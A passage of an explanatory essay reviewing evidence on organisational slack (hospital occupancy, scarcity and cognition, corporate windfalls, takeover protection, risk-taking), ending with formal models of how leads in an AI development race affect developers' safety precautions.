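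Deadlines also have benefits, because patients can die waiting for a good drug. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster approvals under the 1992 law saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. Even if all of Carpenter's findings are right, the law may have prevented more deaths than it caused. The agency could perhaps have saved more lives by relaxing the deadline for the few drugs that needed another month.

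### Full wards

A hospital can cope with a busy day by calling in extra staff, postponing planned operations or moving patients to another ward. When it has used up these options, tired and stressed nurses and doctors have to choose which patients to attend to first. In *Stress on the Ward* (2015), Ludwig Kuntz, Roman Mennicken and Stefan Scholtes argued that the risk to patients should therefore stay fairly low until a hospital is nearly full and then rise sharply.

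A study of 82,280 patients with six dangerous conditions, in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals, estimated that deaths in the first week began to rise when occupancy passed 92.5%. About 17% of the patients were exposed to occupancy above that level, and high occupancy accounted for one in seven of the deaths among them.

The queue formula predicts a steadily steepening curve instead of a sudden jump, and the two can be difficult to tell apart in hospital data. The 92.5% figure is therefore less certain than the general pattern. It comes from data on six conditions in one country, and a small ward would probably have problems at a lower occupancy than a large one.

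Kuntz and his co-authors also calculated that staff brought in only when wards fill up could prevent as many deaths as permanently staffed extra beds, at over 40% less cost. If neighbouring hospitals shared their capacity, deaths from high occupancy would fall by about a third, because the hospitals would rarely all be full on the same day. Both results are calculations from the estimated tipping point, and nobody tested them on real wards. Moving a very ill patient to another hospital also has risks.

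Patients may be sicker on average when hospitals are full, because a flu epidemic has filled the wards or because the hospital is turning away the mildest cases. Other evidence supports the German study's finding but has similar problems. Flemming Madsen and colleagues (2014) examined 2.65 million Danish patients and found death rates 9% higher when bed occupancy was high than when it was low. They also counted deaths within thirty days of admission, which matters because a crowded hospital might send people home too early and never record their deaths.

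Laia Bosque-Mercader and Luigi Siciliani (2023) found more deaths at English hospitals with higher bed occupancy, but they did not find the same link when they followed each hospital over time. Poorly run hospitals might have both full beds and high death rates, perhaps because their patients take longer to recover. However, the English data were yearly, and a yearly average can hide the few very crowded days that matter most in the German study.

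### Thinking when money is short

Staff with no spare capacity may make mistakes because they skip steps. Worrying about a shortage might also make people think less clearly, as Anandi Mani, Sendhil Mullainathan, Eldar Shafir and Jiaying Zhao proposed in *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013). They asked shoppers in a New Jersey mall to think about how they would pay for a car repair, then tested their reasoning and self-control. Richer and poorer shoppers did about equally well when the repair was cheap, but the poorer shoppers did worse when it was expensive.

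They also tested 464 sugarcane farmers in India before the harvest, when money was tight, and again afterwards, when the same farmers did better. Mani and her co-authors argued that money worries use up mental capacity that people need for other tasks.

Jelte Wicherts and Annemarie Scholten soon objected that the mall experiments had divided shoppers into rich and poor at the middle of the income range. When they used each shopper's actual income instead, the individual experiments no longer gave clear results. Mani and her co-authors replied that the effect remained when they combined the experiments.

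Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang ran a larger test in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making* (2016). They randomly assigned low-income Americans to take an online survey shortly before or after payday. Those surveyed before payday had less cash and were spending less, but they did just as well on cognitive tests, took similar risks and made decisions of similar quality.

The one difference was that people were more inclined before payday to take a smaller sum now over a larger one later. They were no more impatient in choices about when to do a boring task. Someone who needs to buy food before payday has a good reason to want money sooner, so this looks more like a shortage of cash than a failure of judgment.

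The days before payday are a mild test of scarcity, since people know when the money is coming and can plan for it, whereas a harvest may bring a farmer most of his income for the year. So the American result doesn't refute the Indian one, but it makes it unlikely that every ordinary shortage of money noticeably impairs people's thinking.

Laboratory studies of scarcity have had mixed results. Anuj Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir (2012) had people play games in which some players received few guesses or little time and others received plenty. Players given little borrowed too much from later rounds, and in one game they seemed mentally worn out afterwards. Other researchers repeated that game with more people in 2018, as part of a large replication project, and did not find the tiredness. The original team published its own larger replications in 2019, in which players given little again borrowed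 too much but were not more worn out. Michael O'Donnell and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 studies from the wider field, and some clearly replicated while some clearly failed.

The best evidence that money worries cause mistakes comes from *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?* (2021). Supreet Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues studied workers in India who were paid for each disposable plate they made, and randomly varied when the workers received wages they had already earned. Workers who received cash earlier paid off debts, produced about 7% more and made fewer careless mistakes. The effect was strongest among the poorest workers.

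The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the original theory. A serious shortage of money can distract people from work that needs close attention, and people with too little of something tend to meet immediate needs in ways that leave them with less later, as when a busy team postpones maintenance. Little evidence supports the idea that scarcity generally lowers intelligence. The studies are also about people who struggle to pay for household essentials, so they are very weak evidence about a well-paid engineer whose employer has fallen behind a rival.

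### Time, rivals and refusals

Patent examiners and hospital wards show most clearly how time affects work when there is no competition, because examiners can't lose a case to a faster colleague and a nurse doesn't lose her job if another ward works faster. FDA reviewers also had no rivals, but the agency risked losing fees if it was slow, which is more like the pressure on a firm than on a ward.

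The protein study is mainly evidence about competition. When Hill and Stein compared projects by the same scientist, high-potential structures were still clearly worse, but the difference in time was no longer clear. Structural genomics groups took about 0.6 years from collecting X-ray data to depositing a structure, compared with 1.7 years for other scientists, mostly because they didn't have to write a paper. Their structures were at least as good. Still, careful work doesn't always need a longer schedule, and rivalry may lead scientists to skip checks that would have taken only a few days. Hill and Stein could not observe the time scientists spent growing crystals, so some of the rushing may have happened before the period they measured.

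An experiment by Leonid Tiokhin and Maxime Derex (2019) isolates the effect of rivalry more cleanly. Players guessed a pattern and could reveal more of it before answering. When they competed to answer first, they looked at less evidence and made more mistakes. A longer deadline would help such a player little if she still expected a rival to answer in the next ten seconds. A competitor who is ahead of her rivals also has more time, but only until one of them catches up.

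Decisions can also shift in one direction without improving, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose 60 out of 100 patent applications deserve a patent, and a hurried examiner grants 80, including all 60 good ones, so she makes 20 mistakes. With more time, she grants only 65. If the 15 additional applications she refuses are all bad, her mistakes fall to 5, but if they are all good, her mistakes rise to 35, even though the grant rate is the same in both cases.

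Frakes and Wasserman addressed this partly by checking whether European and Japanese patent offices had accepted the same inventions. They concluded that the extra patents examiners granted after a promotion were of below-average quality. This supports the view that more time improves decisions, but it doesn't prove that most of those patents were invalid, because borderline cases are below average wherever an office sets its standard.

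The drug studies can't settle the question either, because they cover only drugs that the FDA approved. A hurried reviewer might also reject a good drug, and nobody would count the patients it could have saved. If extra time led reviewers to delay every doubtful drug, safety problems would fall even if the reviewers' judgment had not improved. Deaths on a ward and the fit of a protein model are better measures in this respect, because staff can't improve them just by rejecting more cases.

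Whether extra time leads to more approvals or more refusals probably depends on the default decision when time runs out. A patent examiner who finds nothing wrong must grant the application, so examiners with more time refuse more applications. Where applicants have to prove their case, as with visas, an official with more time might find the missing evidence and approve more people.

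## When slack is wasted or spent on risk

A company can spend an extra $10 million on almost anything, whereas a patent examiner who gets an extra hour will probably spend some of it on the application in front of her. Many economists expect the company's managers to spend the money badly. The managers may make their own lives easier, buy businesses they don't know how to run, or stop looking for problems because the company can now afford them. They may also pay for a bolder attempt to beat their rivals, which could leave everyone else in more danger than if the company had never had the money.

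### Comfort and empire

The economist Harvey Leibenstein argued in 1966 that his colleagues worried too much about monopolies charging high prices and too little about how badly monopolies were run. He used the term X-inefficiency for the gap between what a firm produces and what it could produce with the same workers and machines. In one of his examples, workers at an Egyptian oil refinery had for years produced nearly twice as much as workers at another refinery less than half a mile away. New managers then took over the worse refinery and quickly improved it with the same staff. Leibenstein thought people look for better methods mainly when competition forces them to.

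George Stigler replied in 1976 that much of this waste is something people wanted. If workers at a protected firm choose a gentler pace, they gain leisure, which the output figures leave out. A gentler pace might also prevent accidents. But a manager who enjoys a comfortable life may avoid the unpleasant parts of safety work, such as telling a popular foreman that his section failed an inspection.

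Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that ambition can lead managers to waste spare cash. He defined free cash flow as the money left after a company has paid for every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders would like to have this money, but managers prefer to keep it because running a larger company brings them more pay and prestige. After oil prices rose in the 1970s, oil companies had far more cash than good projects. They kept exploring for oil even when the expected returns were poor, and some bought unrelated businesses, as Mobil did when it acquired the department-store chain Montgomery Ward.

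Jensen's remedy for waste was debt. Suppose a company earns 10 a year and has good projects that cost 4, including repairs to its machines. Its managers have 6 to waste. If the company owes its lenders 5 a year, its managers have only 1 to waste, and the good projects still go ahead. But if earnings fall to 8 in a bad year, the company has only 3 left after paying its lenders, and one of the good projects has to wait. Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries rose with debt, which suggests that companies often postpone spending on safety. Debt can therefore reduce both waste and care, and the best amount depends on how much a company would otherwise waste and how often it has bad years.

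### Eleven companies that won in court

*What do firms do with cash windfalls?* (Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1994) examines how managers used large lawsuit awards that brought their companies no new business opportunities. Most of the suits concerned products the company no longer made or contracts the other side had broken years before. Of 110 companies that had won or lost such cases, 11 winners met all the study's conditions. The median award, after tax and legal fees, was worth 22% of the company's assets.

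These companies had little reason to expand. Investors valued the median company at only about half the book value of its assets, which suggests they expected new investment to lose money. If the managers were working for the shareholders, they should have paid out most of the award or used it to reduce debt.

| Use of the money | Median, as a share of the award |
|---|---|
| Buying other businesses | 101% |
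| Extra cash pay for the top three executives | 16% |
| Extra purchases of the company's own shares | 15% |
| Extra yearly investment in plant and equipment | 6% |
| Extra dividends | 0% |

The companies could spend more than the whole award on acquisitions because most of them also borrowed more. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt-collection business, and sold two of its three new businesses within two years. The companies used share purchases mostly to buy out large shareholders who might have challenged the managers.

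Blanchard and colleagues estimated that after three years the median company was worth $31 million less than if it had put its investment money in a bank account at 10% interest. That figure depends on the method, and by one of their other two measures the median loss was close to zero. They also say the sample is too small for definite conclusions. It consists mainly of companies in poor businesses, so a company with many good projects might use a windfall much better. Jamesbury, a maker of mechanical equipment, started building a plant for its new products after its award.

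Three of the companies made no significant acquisitions, and all three merged with other companies within three years. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that saving the cash makes a company an attractive takeover target, so even a sensible manager may have to waste it to keep the company independent. If this is right, a company can't easily keep money in reserve for an emergency. The reserve protects the company against bankruptcy, but an outsider may buy the company to get the money, and the managers may then lose their jobs.

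A company could waste most of a windfall and still become somewhat safer, so none of this contradicts the evidence that extra cash reduces injuries. The median award in the sample was $8.9 million, and 6% of that is about $530,000 a year, which would pay for many machine guards. UNC Resources closed its uranium operations after its award and faced environmental cleanup costs of roughly $93 million, about 54% of the award. The money helped it pay for the cleanup, but the law presumably gave it little choice about cleaning up once it closed the mines.

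### Managers who no longer fear a takeover

A manager can also gain slack when her job becomes safer, even if she receives no money. In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes and usually replaces them. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. A buyer who took a large stake without the board's approval had to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets. Many buyers needed those sales to repay what they had borrowed.

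The laws applied to companies registered in the state, wherever their factories were. This let Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, compare two New York factories, one owned by a Delaware company and the other by a California company, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. Both factories faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware company's managers gained new protection.

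In the main estimates, the protected managers closed about a quarter fewer factories each year and opened about a quarter fewer, so their companies stayed the same size. The one sign of expansion was in head offices and similar establishments, where staff numbers rose by about a tenth. Factory workers' wages rose by about 1% and office workers' by about 4%, while productivity and return on capital both fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that many managers want to avoid difficult decisions and quarrels with their staff.

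Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that the laws hurt performance only in industries with little competition. Where competition was strong, managers apparently could not relax even when their company was protected from takeover. This is good evidence that competition removes slack, and that some of that slack is waste. However, Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry showed in 2018 that results based on these laws can change when researchers account for other legal changes at the time, including court rulings on takeover defences. The estimates for any one outcome are therefore less secure than they first appear.

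The quiet life's effect on safety is unclear. The average factory became older, and old machines may be more dangerous. But a manager who raises wages to keep the peace might also fix a hazard that workers complain about. She has no particular reason to worry about people outside the factory, because they can't make her working day unpleasant.

Shielded managers do seem to avoid one kind of risk. *Playing It Safe* (2014) used the same laws to study managers who are cautious for their own sake. In the 2016 version, Todd Gormley and David Matsa reported that protected companies had less volatile share prices and were less likely to get into financial trouble, partly because managers bought unrelated businesses that produced steady cash. These managers used their freedom to be careful mainly with their own careers. Buying a bakery gives a chemical company a steadier income but doesn't make its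 chemical plant any safer.

### Problems that pressure exposes

Slack can also hide faults. Suppose one machine makes brackets and the next uses 100 a day. If the factory keeps 500 brackets in stock and uses the oldest first, the first machine can make only faulty brackets for five days before anyone tries to fit one. With only 20 in stock, someone finds the fault in about a fifth of a day. This is one reason manufacturers copied Toyota's practice of holding few parts.

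Spare money can have the same effect. A rich company can compensate every customer whose appliance catches fire without asking why, while a company that can't afford the compensation has to find the cause. But someone must have time to investigate once a fault appears, so a factory probably does best with few spare parts and some spare engineers. Low stocks also expose only faults that interrupt production, so they don't reveal problems such as a chemical leaking slowly into a river.

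The iron ore mines around the Great Lakes show how much waste can build up when producers are protected from competition. For nearly a century, high transport costs kept foreign ore out of the region's steel market. Then steel production fell in the early 1980s, ore prices in Europe collapsed, and Brazilian mines offered to deliver ore to Chicago for less than the local price. *What Determines Productivity?* (Schmitz, 2005) found that output per worker in the American and Canadian industries doubled within a few years, after hardly changing in the previous decade. Closing the worst mines explained little of the gain, and the technology barely changed.

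The main change was to the rules about which jobs each worker could do. Before the crisis, machine operators were not allowed to make even simple repairs to their own machines. They had to wait for a repair worker, and each of the nearly 30 classes of repair worker could do only certain jobs. The mines later estimated that for every five operators who could look after their own machines, they needed two fewer repair workers. The largest mine in Minnesota returned to its earlier output with half as many employees. It cut about three-quarters of its repair jobs, which reduced repair workers from about 50% of its workforce to 25%.

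Managers surely already knew about the 30 classes of repair worker, but the crisis made people willing to solve the problem. The earlier arrangement fits Cyert and March's idea of slack, since everyone in the coalition received more than the minimum. *Mining Surplus* (Greenwood and Weiss, 2013) describes it as a division of surplus profits between the business and the unions, and local towns also took a share through a tax on ore. Once a quarter of Minnesota's mines had shut down, miners accepted changes that they had resisted for years. In an earlier comparison that Schmitz describes, productivity also rose sharply in other national industries under heavy pressure but changed little in Australia and Brazil, where the mines faced little threat.

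This is probably the strongest case against protecting firms from competition, since the protected mines had wasted so much for so long. It doesn't show whether competition made the mines safer, because output per worker can rise whether a mine becomes safer or more dangerous. An operator who can tighten a loose bolt himself may prevent an accident that would have happened while he waited for a repair worker. But a mine that has cut three-quarters of its repair jobs may have nobody free to inspect a conveyor that still seems to work.

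### Too little and too much

If some slack helps and a lot of it breeds waste, there should be a best amount in between. Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, argued that slack lets people try more ideas but also weakens discipline over which ideas they pursue. Suppose slack, s, runs from 0 to 1. A department tries 10s ideas a year, and a share 1 − s of them are any good, because managers with more slack reject fewer bad ones. The number of good ideas is then

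10s × (1 − s)

At s = 0.2 the department tries two ideas and gets 1.6 good ones on average. At 0.5 it tries five and gets 2.5, the maximum. At 0.8 it tries eight and gets only 1.6, but it has also paid for the other 6.4. A graph of good ideas against s is an inverted U.

Nohria and Gulati tested the idea on 264 departments of two multinational companies. They asked managers how much output would fall if their department lost a tenth of its staff time or budget, and found the most innovation in departments with moderate slack. In *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?* (1997), they used the same survey to argue that companies should avoid having too little or too much. The result covers only two companies and relies on managers to report their own slack honestly, though those who fear budget cuts have good reason to understate it.

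Many researchers have since reported inverted Us between slack and profit, often on weak evidence. They usually fit a curve to the data and check whether it bends, but a curve can bend without turning down within the range of the data. Suppose profit follows 10s − s², where s is slack. Profit then peaks at s = 5, but if no firm in the sample has slack above 2, profit rises with slack across the whole sample, and the estimated best amount is a guess about firms that nobody has observed.

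In *An empirical analysis on the curvilinear relationship between slack and firm performance*, Argilés-Bosch, Garcia-Blandón and colleagues checked at what level of slack performance peaked, using data on more than 1,400 American industrial companies from 1979 to 2009. Most of the relationships were curved, but for results one year ahead, only one curve had a turning point reliably inside the range of the data. That curve compared a company's ratio of equity to debt with its return on assets, and about 90% of the observations were below the peak.

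Whether slack helped or hurt also depended on the kind of slack and on whether success meant profit or sales growth. Companies with more slack tied up in stocks, equipment and overheads later had lower profits but faster-growing sales, roughly as Jensen would predict for managers who care about size. Companies with a larger cushion of short-term assets over short-term debts had higher profits but slower growth. Holding more cash mostly went with worse results, especially over several years.

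However, the sample includes only companies with at least twenty years of data. If slack mainly helps companies survive disasters, the results would miss much of its benefit, because companies that failed for lack of slack would not be in the sample. The results also concern profit and sales rather than innovation, so they don't refute Nohria and Gulati. They do show that nobody should quote an ideal level of slack for companies in general.

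### Slack and profit

When researchers combine many studies, slack usually goes with better financial results. Daniel, Lohrke and colleagues (2004), in *Slack Resources and Firm Performance*, pooled 80 samples from 66 studies, with 54,249 observations. Available, recoverable and potential slack were all positively linked to performance.

Slack and performance may be linked partly because profit creates slack, since a company that has a good year ends it with more cash. Daniel and colleagues expected slack from earlier years to predict performance better than slack measured in the same year, because companies need time to turn resources into profit. They found no such difference for recoverable and potential slack. We would expect this result if profit produced much of the slack, but it isn't proof, because slack changes slowly and last year's figure is often nearly the same as this year's.

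Carnes, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship*, combined later studies as well to ask how companies turn slack into better results. They found that slack worked partly by changing how companies compete. It affected both competitive aggressiveness, which roughly means making more moves against rivals and making them faster, and competitive complexity, which means using a wider variety of moves. Slack also affected results in other ways.

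This should worry anyone who hopes that spare resources will slow a race. If companies benefit from slack by launching more products and cutting prices more often, they are spending it on more competition. Their rivals then have to respond, which uses up the rivals' slack too. But the moves in this research are typically ordinary, and launching new shampoos more often does no harm, so the finding matters for safety only in industries where moving faster means testing less.

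How managers use slack may also depend on the country. Vanacker, Zahra and Collewaert argue that national institutions limit managers' discretion over resources and therefore influence how slack affects performance. An average over 66 studies can hide such differences between countries.

Profit is also a poor guide to whether a company spent its slack on care or wasted it. The firm in the opening example could buy a safety test that cost 1.5 and saved the firm 0.4 and outsiders 2.4. Buying the test with slack would lower the firm's profits by 1.1 on average, so the test would look like waste in a study of slack and profit. The same problem affects some of the evidence for the quiet life, since a company that slows its machines to protect workers also becomes less productive. But we can't assume that such precautions explain much of the lost productivity.

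### Rich, frightened or behind

Slack might lead a company to take more risks or fewer, and the main theories of risk-taking disagree about which. Cyert and March thought companies with slack experiment more because they can absorb failures. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued in 1981 that organizations under threat become rigid. Their leaders centralize decisions, listen to fewer people and fall back on familiar routines. This tends to make them more cautious, but they may also cling to a familiar routine that is dangerous.

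Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, predicts almost the opposite for companies in trouble. When people in their experiments had to choose between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% took the gamble, although it cost more on average. When the same sums were gains, 80% took the certain 3,000. People who see themselves as losing will often gamble to get back to where they were.

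James March and Zur Shapira suggested reconciling these views by assuming that a manager's willingness to take risks depends on whether she is thinking about a target or about survival. Suppose a company fails if its resources fall below 0, and its managers want to reach 10. They can choose a safe project that adds 2, or a gamble that is equally likely to add 10 or lose 6. Both add 2 on average.

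| Resources now | After the safe project | After the gamble | What the managers might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 13 or −3 | Play safe to survive, or gamble to reach the target |
| 7 | 9 | 17 or 1 | Gamble, since only the gamble can reach the target |
| 9 | 11 | 19 or 3 | Play safe, since the safe project reaches the target |
| 20 | 22 | 30 or 14 | Whatever interests them |

More slack can therefore make a company either more cautious or more willing to take risks. Going from 3 to 7 removes the fear of ruin and makes the gamble more attractive. Going from 7 to 9 makes the company cautious, and going from 9 to 20 frees it to experiment again.

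The evidence on slack and risk looks mixed. Jitendra Singh (1986) surveyed executives of American and Canadian companies and found that companies with good results took fewer risks. But good results also built up slack, and companies with more slack tied up in staff and overheads took more risks. Philip Bromiley (1991) measured risk by how much stock analysts disagreed about a company's future earnings. He found that companies took more risk when they had poor results and little slack, and that the risks tended to make their results even worse.

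The two studies conflict on slack, perhaps because they measured different things. An executive who approves an ambitious research project takes a risk in Singh's sense, but analysts may hardly change their forecasts if the company is large. Pino Audia and Henrich Greve (2006) later found that small Japanese shipbuilders expanded their factories less when their results were disappointing, while large ones did not cut back and sometimes expanded more. Small shipbuilders had more reason to be cautious because a failed expansion could ruin them, while a large one could survive the loss. *Organizational responses to performance feedback*, a 2021 review of 113 studies, likewise treats the response to good or bad results as dependent on circumstances.

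Most of this research defines risk as something that might go badly for the company, so its findings don't directly show how careful companies are. Bromiley also argued that companies take the fewest risks when their slack is about where they want it, because managers are satisfied and keep to their routines. Yet in Madsen's study, airlines whose profits were close to target had the most accidents. An airline close to its target could therefore be taking the least commercial risk while taking the most risk with its passengers' safety.

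The most worrying case is a rich company that thinks it is losing. It can pay for a large gamble without risking bankruptcy, so its managers don't have the fear that makes poor companies cautious, but they still want to catch up. In the table, this company has 7, and even with a gift of 0.5, the safe project would leave it short of its target. A rich company can easily be in this position if its managers measure themselves against the industry leader, because their target moves whenever the leader does.

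## A lead over rivals in a technology race

A company that regards second place as failure has no more slack than its lead over rivals, however rich it is. A lead is harder to keep than money because it shrinks when the company delays or a rival speeds up.

Most research on such leads uses formal models, because competitors rarely reveal exactly how far ahead or behind they are. Modellers disagree about whether a longer lead makes a race safer, mainly because they make different assumptions about what the second-place competitor can do.

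### How safe a leader can afford to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race to build the first powerful artificial intelligence. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

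A team loses one point of score for each point of safety, so capability and safety are in the same units. A lead of 0.1 is therefore a tenth of the score a team loses by going from no precautions to complete safety.

A team gets 1 if it wins with a successful project. If a rival succeeds instead, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, meaning how much it minds the rival winning. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

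Now suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader is 0.1 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. The follower can accept second place or overtake by choosing a safety level more than 0.1 below the leader's.

| Leader's safety | Follower's payoff if it stays behind | Most the follower can get by overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

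If the leader chooses complete safety, the follower does better by overtaking. The leader then has to cut its own safety to get back in front, and both keep cutting until the leader's safety is down to 0.2. At that point the follower gains nothing by overtaking, because its winning project would fail nine times out of ten.

The same reasoning works for any lead. If the lead is Δ, overtaking gives the follower at most s − Δ, and staying behind gives it (1 − e)s. It stays behind if

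s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ / e

The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ / e, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as e. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula for the top team. With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives safety of 0.2, and a lead of 0.5 gives complete safety.

At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so the size of its head start limits the precautions it can take. When enmity is lower, the leader can be safer than its lead alone would allow, because the follower also fears causing a disaster. The leader's slack therefore depends partly on its rival's attitude.

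*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses this result to study developers' promises to give away part of any extremely large profits. If the winner gives half of the prize to causes that every team values as highly as its own victory, losing hurts half as much. Enmity of 0.5 then works like enmity of 0.25, and a lead of 0.1 results in safety of 0.4 instead of 0.2. The effect is smaller if the teams care less about the causes, and it disappears if they expect the winner to break its promise.

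The leader in this model already wants to be careful, because a disaster would wipe out everything it would have won, so a lead only has to make caution possible. The firm in the opening example, which would pay for 5 out of 35 in damage, would have much less reason to use a lead to improve safety.

### Knowing who is ahead

A team can use its lead only if it knows it has one, but when teams learn who is ahead, some find out that they have no lead. Armstrong and colleagues compared races in which teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's. They assumed that each team's capability is random, between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, teams differ a lot in capability, so cutting corners is less likely to decide the winner.

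Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The zeros look surprising, so we check the first one here. Suppose both teams are completely safe and one of them cuts its safety by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.005, and winning is worth 1 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.005 on average. But in the half of cases where it would have won already, it now has an extra 1% chance of disaster. This is an expected loss of 0.005, which cancels the gain, so the team has no reason to cut its safety.

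With five teams, the same cut raises a team's chance of winning by 0.005. But the team would have won only a fifth of the time, so the extra danger offsets just 0.002 of that gain. Every team therefore cuts its safety.

When teams know only their own capabilities, strong teams take precautions and weak ones take risks. A disaster is then likely only if the winner is fairly weak. When everyone's capability is public, even a strong team has to take risks if a rival is just behind it. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the chance of disaster is 42% if capabilities are public and 56% if they are private.

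Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because they shrink the leader's margin. When µ is 2, the average lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. The exception is a race in which teams know only their own capabilities and those capabilities vary widely. With more teams, at least one is likely to be strong enough to win without taking risks. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the chance of disaster in such a race is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

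In the preliminary draft *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) objected that in this model the team with the highest score always wins, even by a tiny margin, whereas luck also matters in real projects. When they let a team with a slightly lower score win some of the time, public knowledge was often safer than private knowledge. Teams compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close, and the second effect is larger only when small leads almost always decide the race.

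Emery and colleagues also allowed the loser's carelessness to contribute to a disaster. This change made the race more dangerous for plausible values, partly because losing teams tend to be weaker and take fewer precautions. Each team also has some reason to rely on the other's precautions instead of taking its own. So even a leader with a comfortable margin can't make the race safe if its rival releases something dangerous a few months later.

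### The competitor that falls behind

A team that is behind might also try to win immediately with a technology it doesn't fully understand. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary draft, studies this possibility in a race between two states for a military or political advantage. In each period, a state can wait to learn more about the technology, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

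A simplified calculation shows why a state that is behind might gamble. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys its present technology, it has a 20% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 70% chance of failing harmlessly and losing. It counts a disaster as a harm of 1 and losing as a harm of e, its enmity. The expected harm is e from waiting and 0.1 + 0.7e from deploying, so deploying is better if e is above about 0.33.

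If the state is so far behind that its chance of winning is only 2%, its expected loss from deploying is 0.1 + 0.88e, and it will deploy only if e is above about 0.83. A state in the model may also catch up while it waits, which gives it another reason to wait.

The most dangerous competitor is one that hates losing, is clearly behind, and still has a reasonable chance of winning by cutting corners. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful technology more safely because it understands the technology better. Stafford and colleagues found that, under fairly broad conditions, a close race between bitter rivals is safer than one in which a capable competitor has fallen behind.

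The result reverses when enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is too weak. The laggard then waits, and the danger increases if it catches up. When both states care little about losing, neither takes any risk until one has mastered the technology.

A reckless laggard may cause the leader to hurry too. If the leader expects the other state to deploy something dangerous next year, it can reduce the chance of that disaster by winning this year, even at some risk of causing one itself. Even a large lead in skill then gives the leader little time, because the laggard is willing to deploy before its technology is safe.

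Prospect theory predicts that people who see themselves as losing will accept bad gambles, but the laggard in this model doesn't have to misjudge anything. It gambles because losing the race would be nearly as bad for it as a disaster, and because the other state would bear half the harm from a disaster.

A leader that spends its time on safety research may not solve the problem either. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is above about 20%, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and they deploy only the weaker version if they are tied. Research that cut the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because the states would start taking a risk they had been avoiding. Safety research clearly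 helps once the states would deploy their most powerful versions anyway, which happens more often when enmity is high.

Stafford and colleagues looked at the safest outcome whenever their model allowed more than one, so real rivals might do worse. They also warned against concluding that outsiders should help the laggard catch up, since help might turn a state that had given up into one with just enough technology to gamble. Reducing enmity is less likely to backfire, since lower enmity never increased the danger in their model.

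### What a three-month lead buys

The competitors in these models either choose their level of safety once or decide when to deploy. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any time, which makes it possible to study whether a leader would use its lead to slow down and what would happen when its rival caught up.

Each firm can develop its technology at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the total progress it has made. The safety threshold is the level of capability that current safety knowledge can handle. It rises at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than racing. There is no risk while neither firm is above the threshold. Once the more advanced firm is above it, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The risk may increase as that firm gets further above the threshold.

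Even after a pause begins, an existing technology remains dangerous until the threshold catches up with it. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm's capability, so a firm that is behind adds no danger of its own, unlike the laggard in Stafford's model.

We can measure both capability and safety in months of racing. Suppose a leader is three months ahead of its rival, and the safety threshold rises half as fast as a racing competitor's capability. If the leader pauses while its rival keeps racing, the rival catches up after three months, and the threshold rises by one and a half months' worth of progress in that time. This is enough if the leader started no more than one and a half months above the threshold.

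| Leader's capability above the threshold | What the leader can do with its lead |
|---|---|
| None | Advance at half speed, staying safe, for six months before the rival draws level |
| 1 month | Pause for two months until safety catches up, then advance at half speed for two more |
| 1.5 months | Pause for three months, when safety and the rival arrive together |
| 3 months | Pause for three months, but still be 1.5 months above the threshold when the rival arrives |

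If safety knowledge advanced at only a quarter of the racing speed, the same three-month pause would gain three-quarters of a month. A lead is therefore worth more when safety knowledge is improving quickly. In this model the leader can't speed up safety research, so a real company that moved staff from product development to safety might gain more from the same three months.

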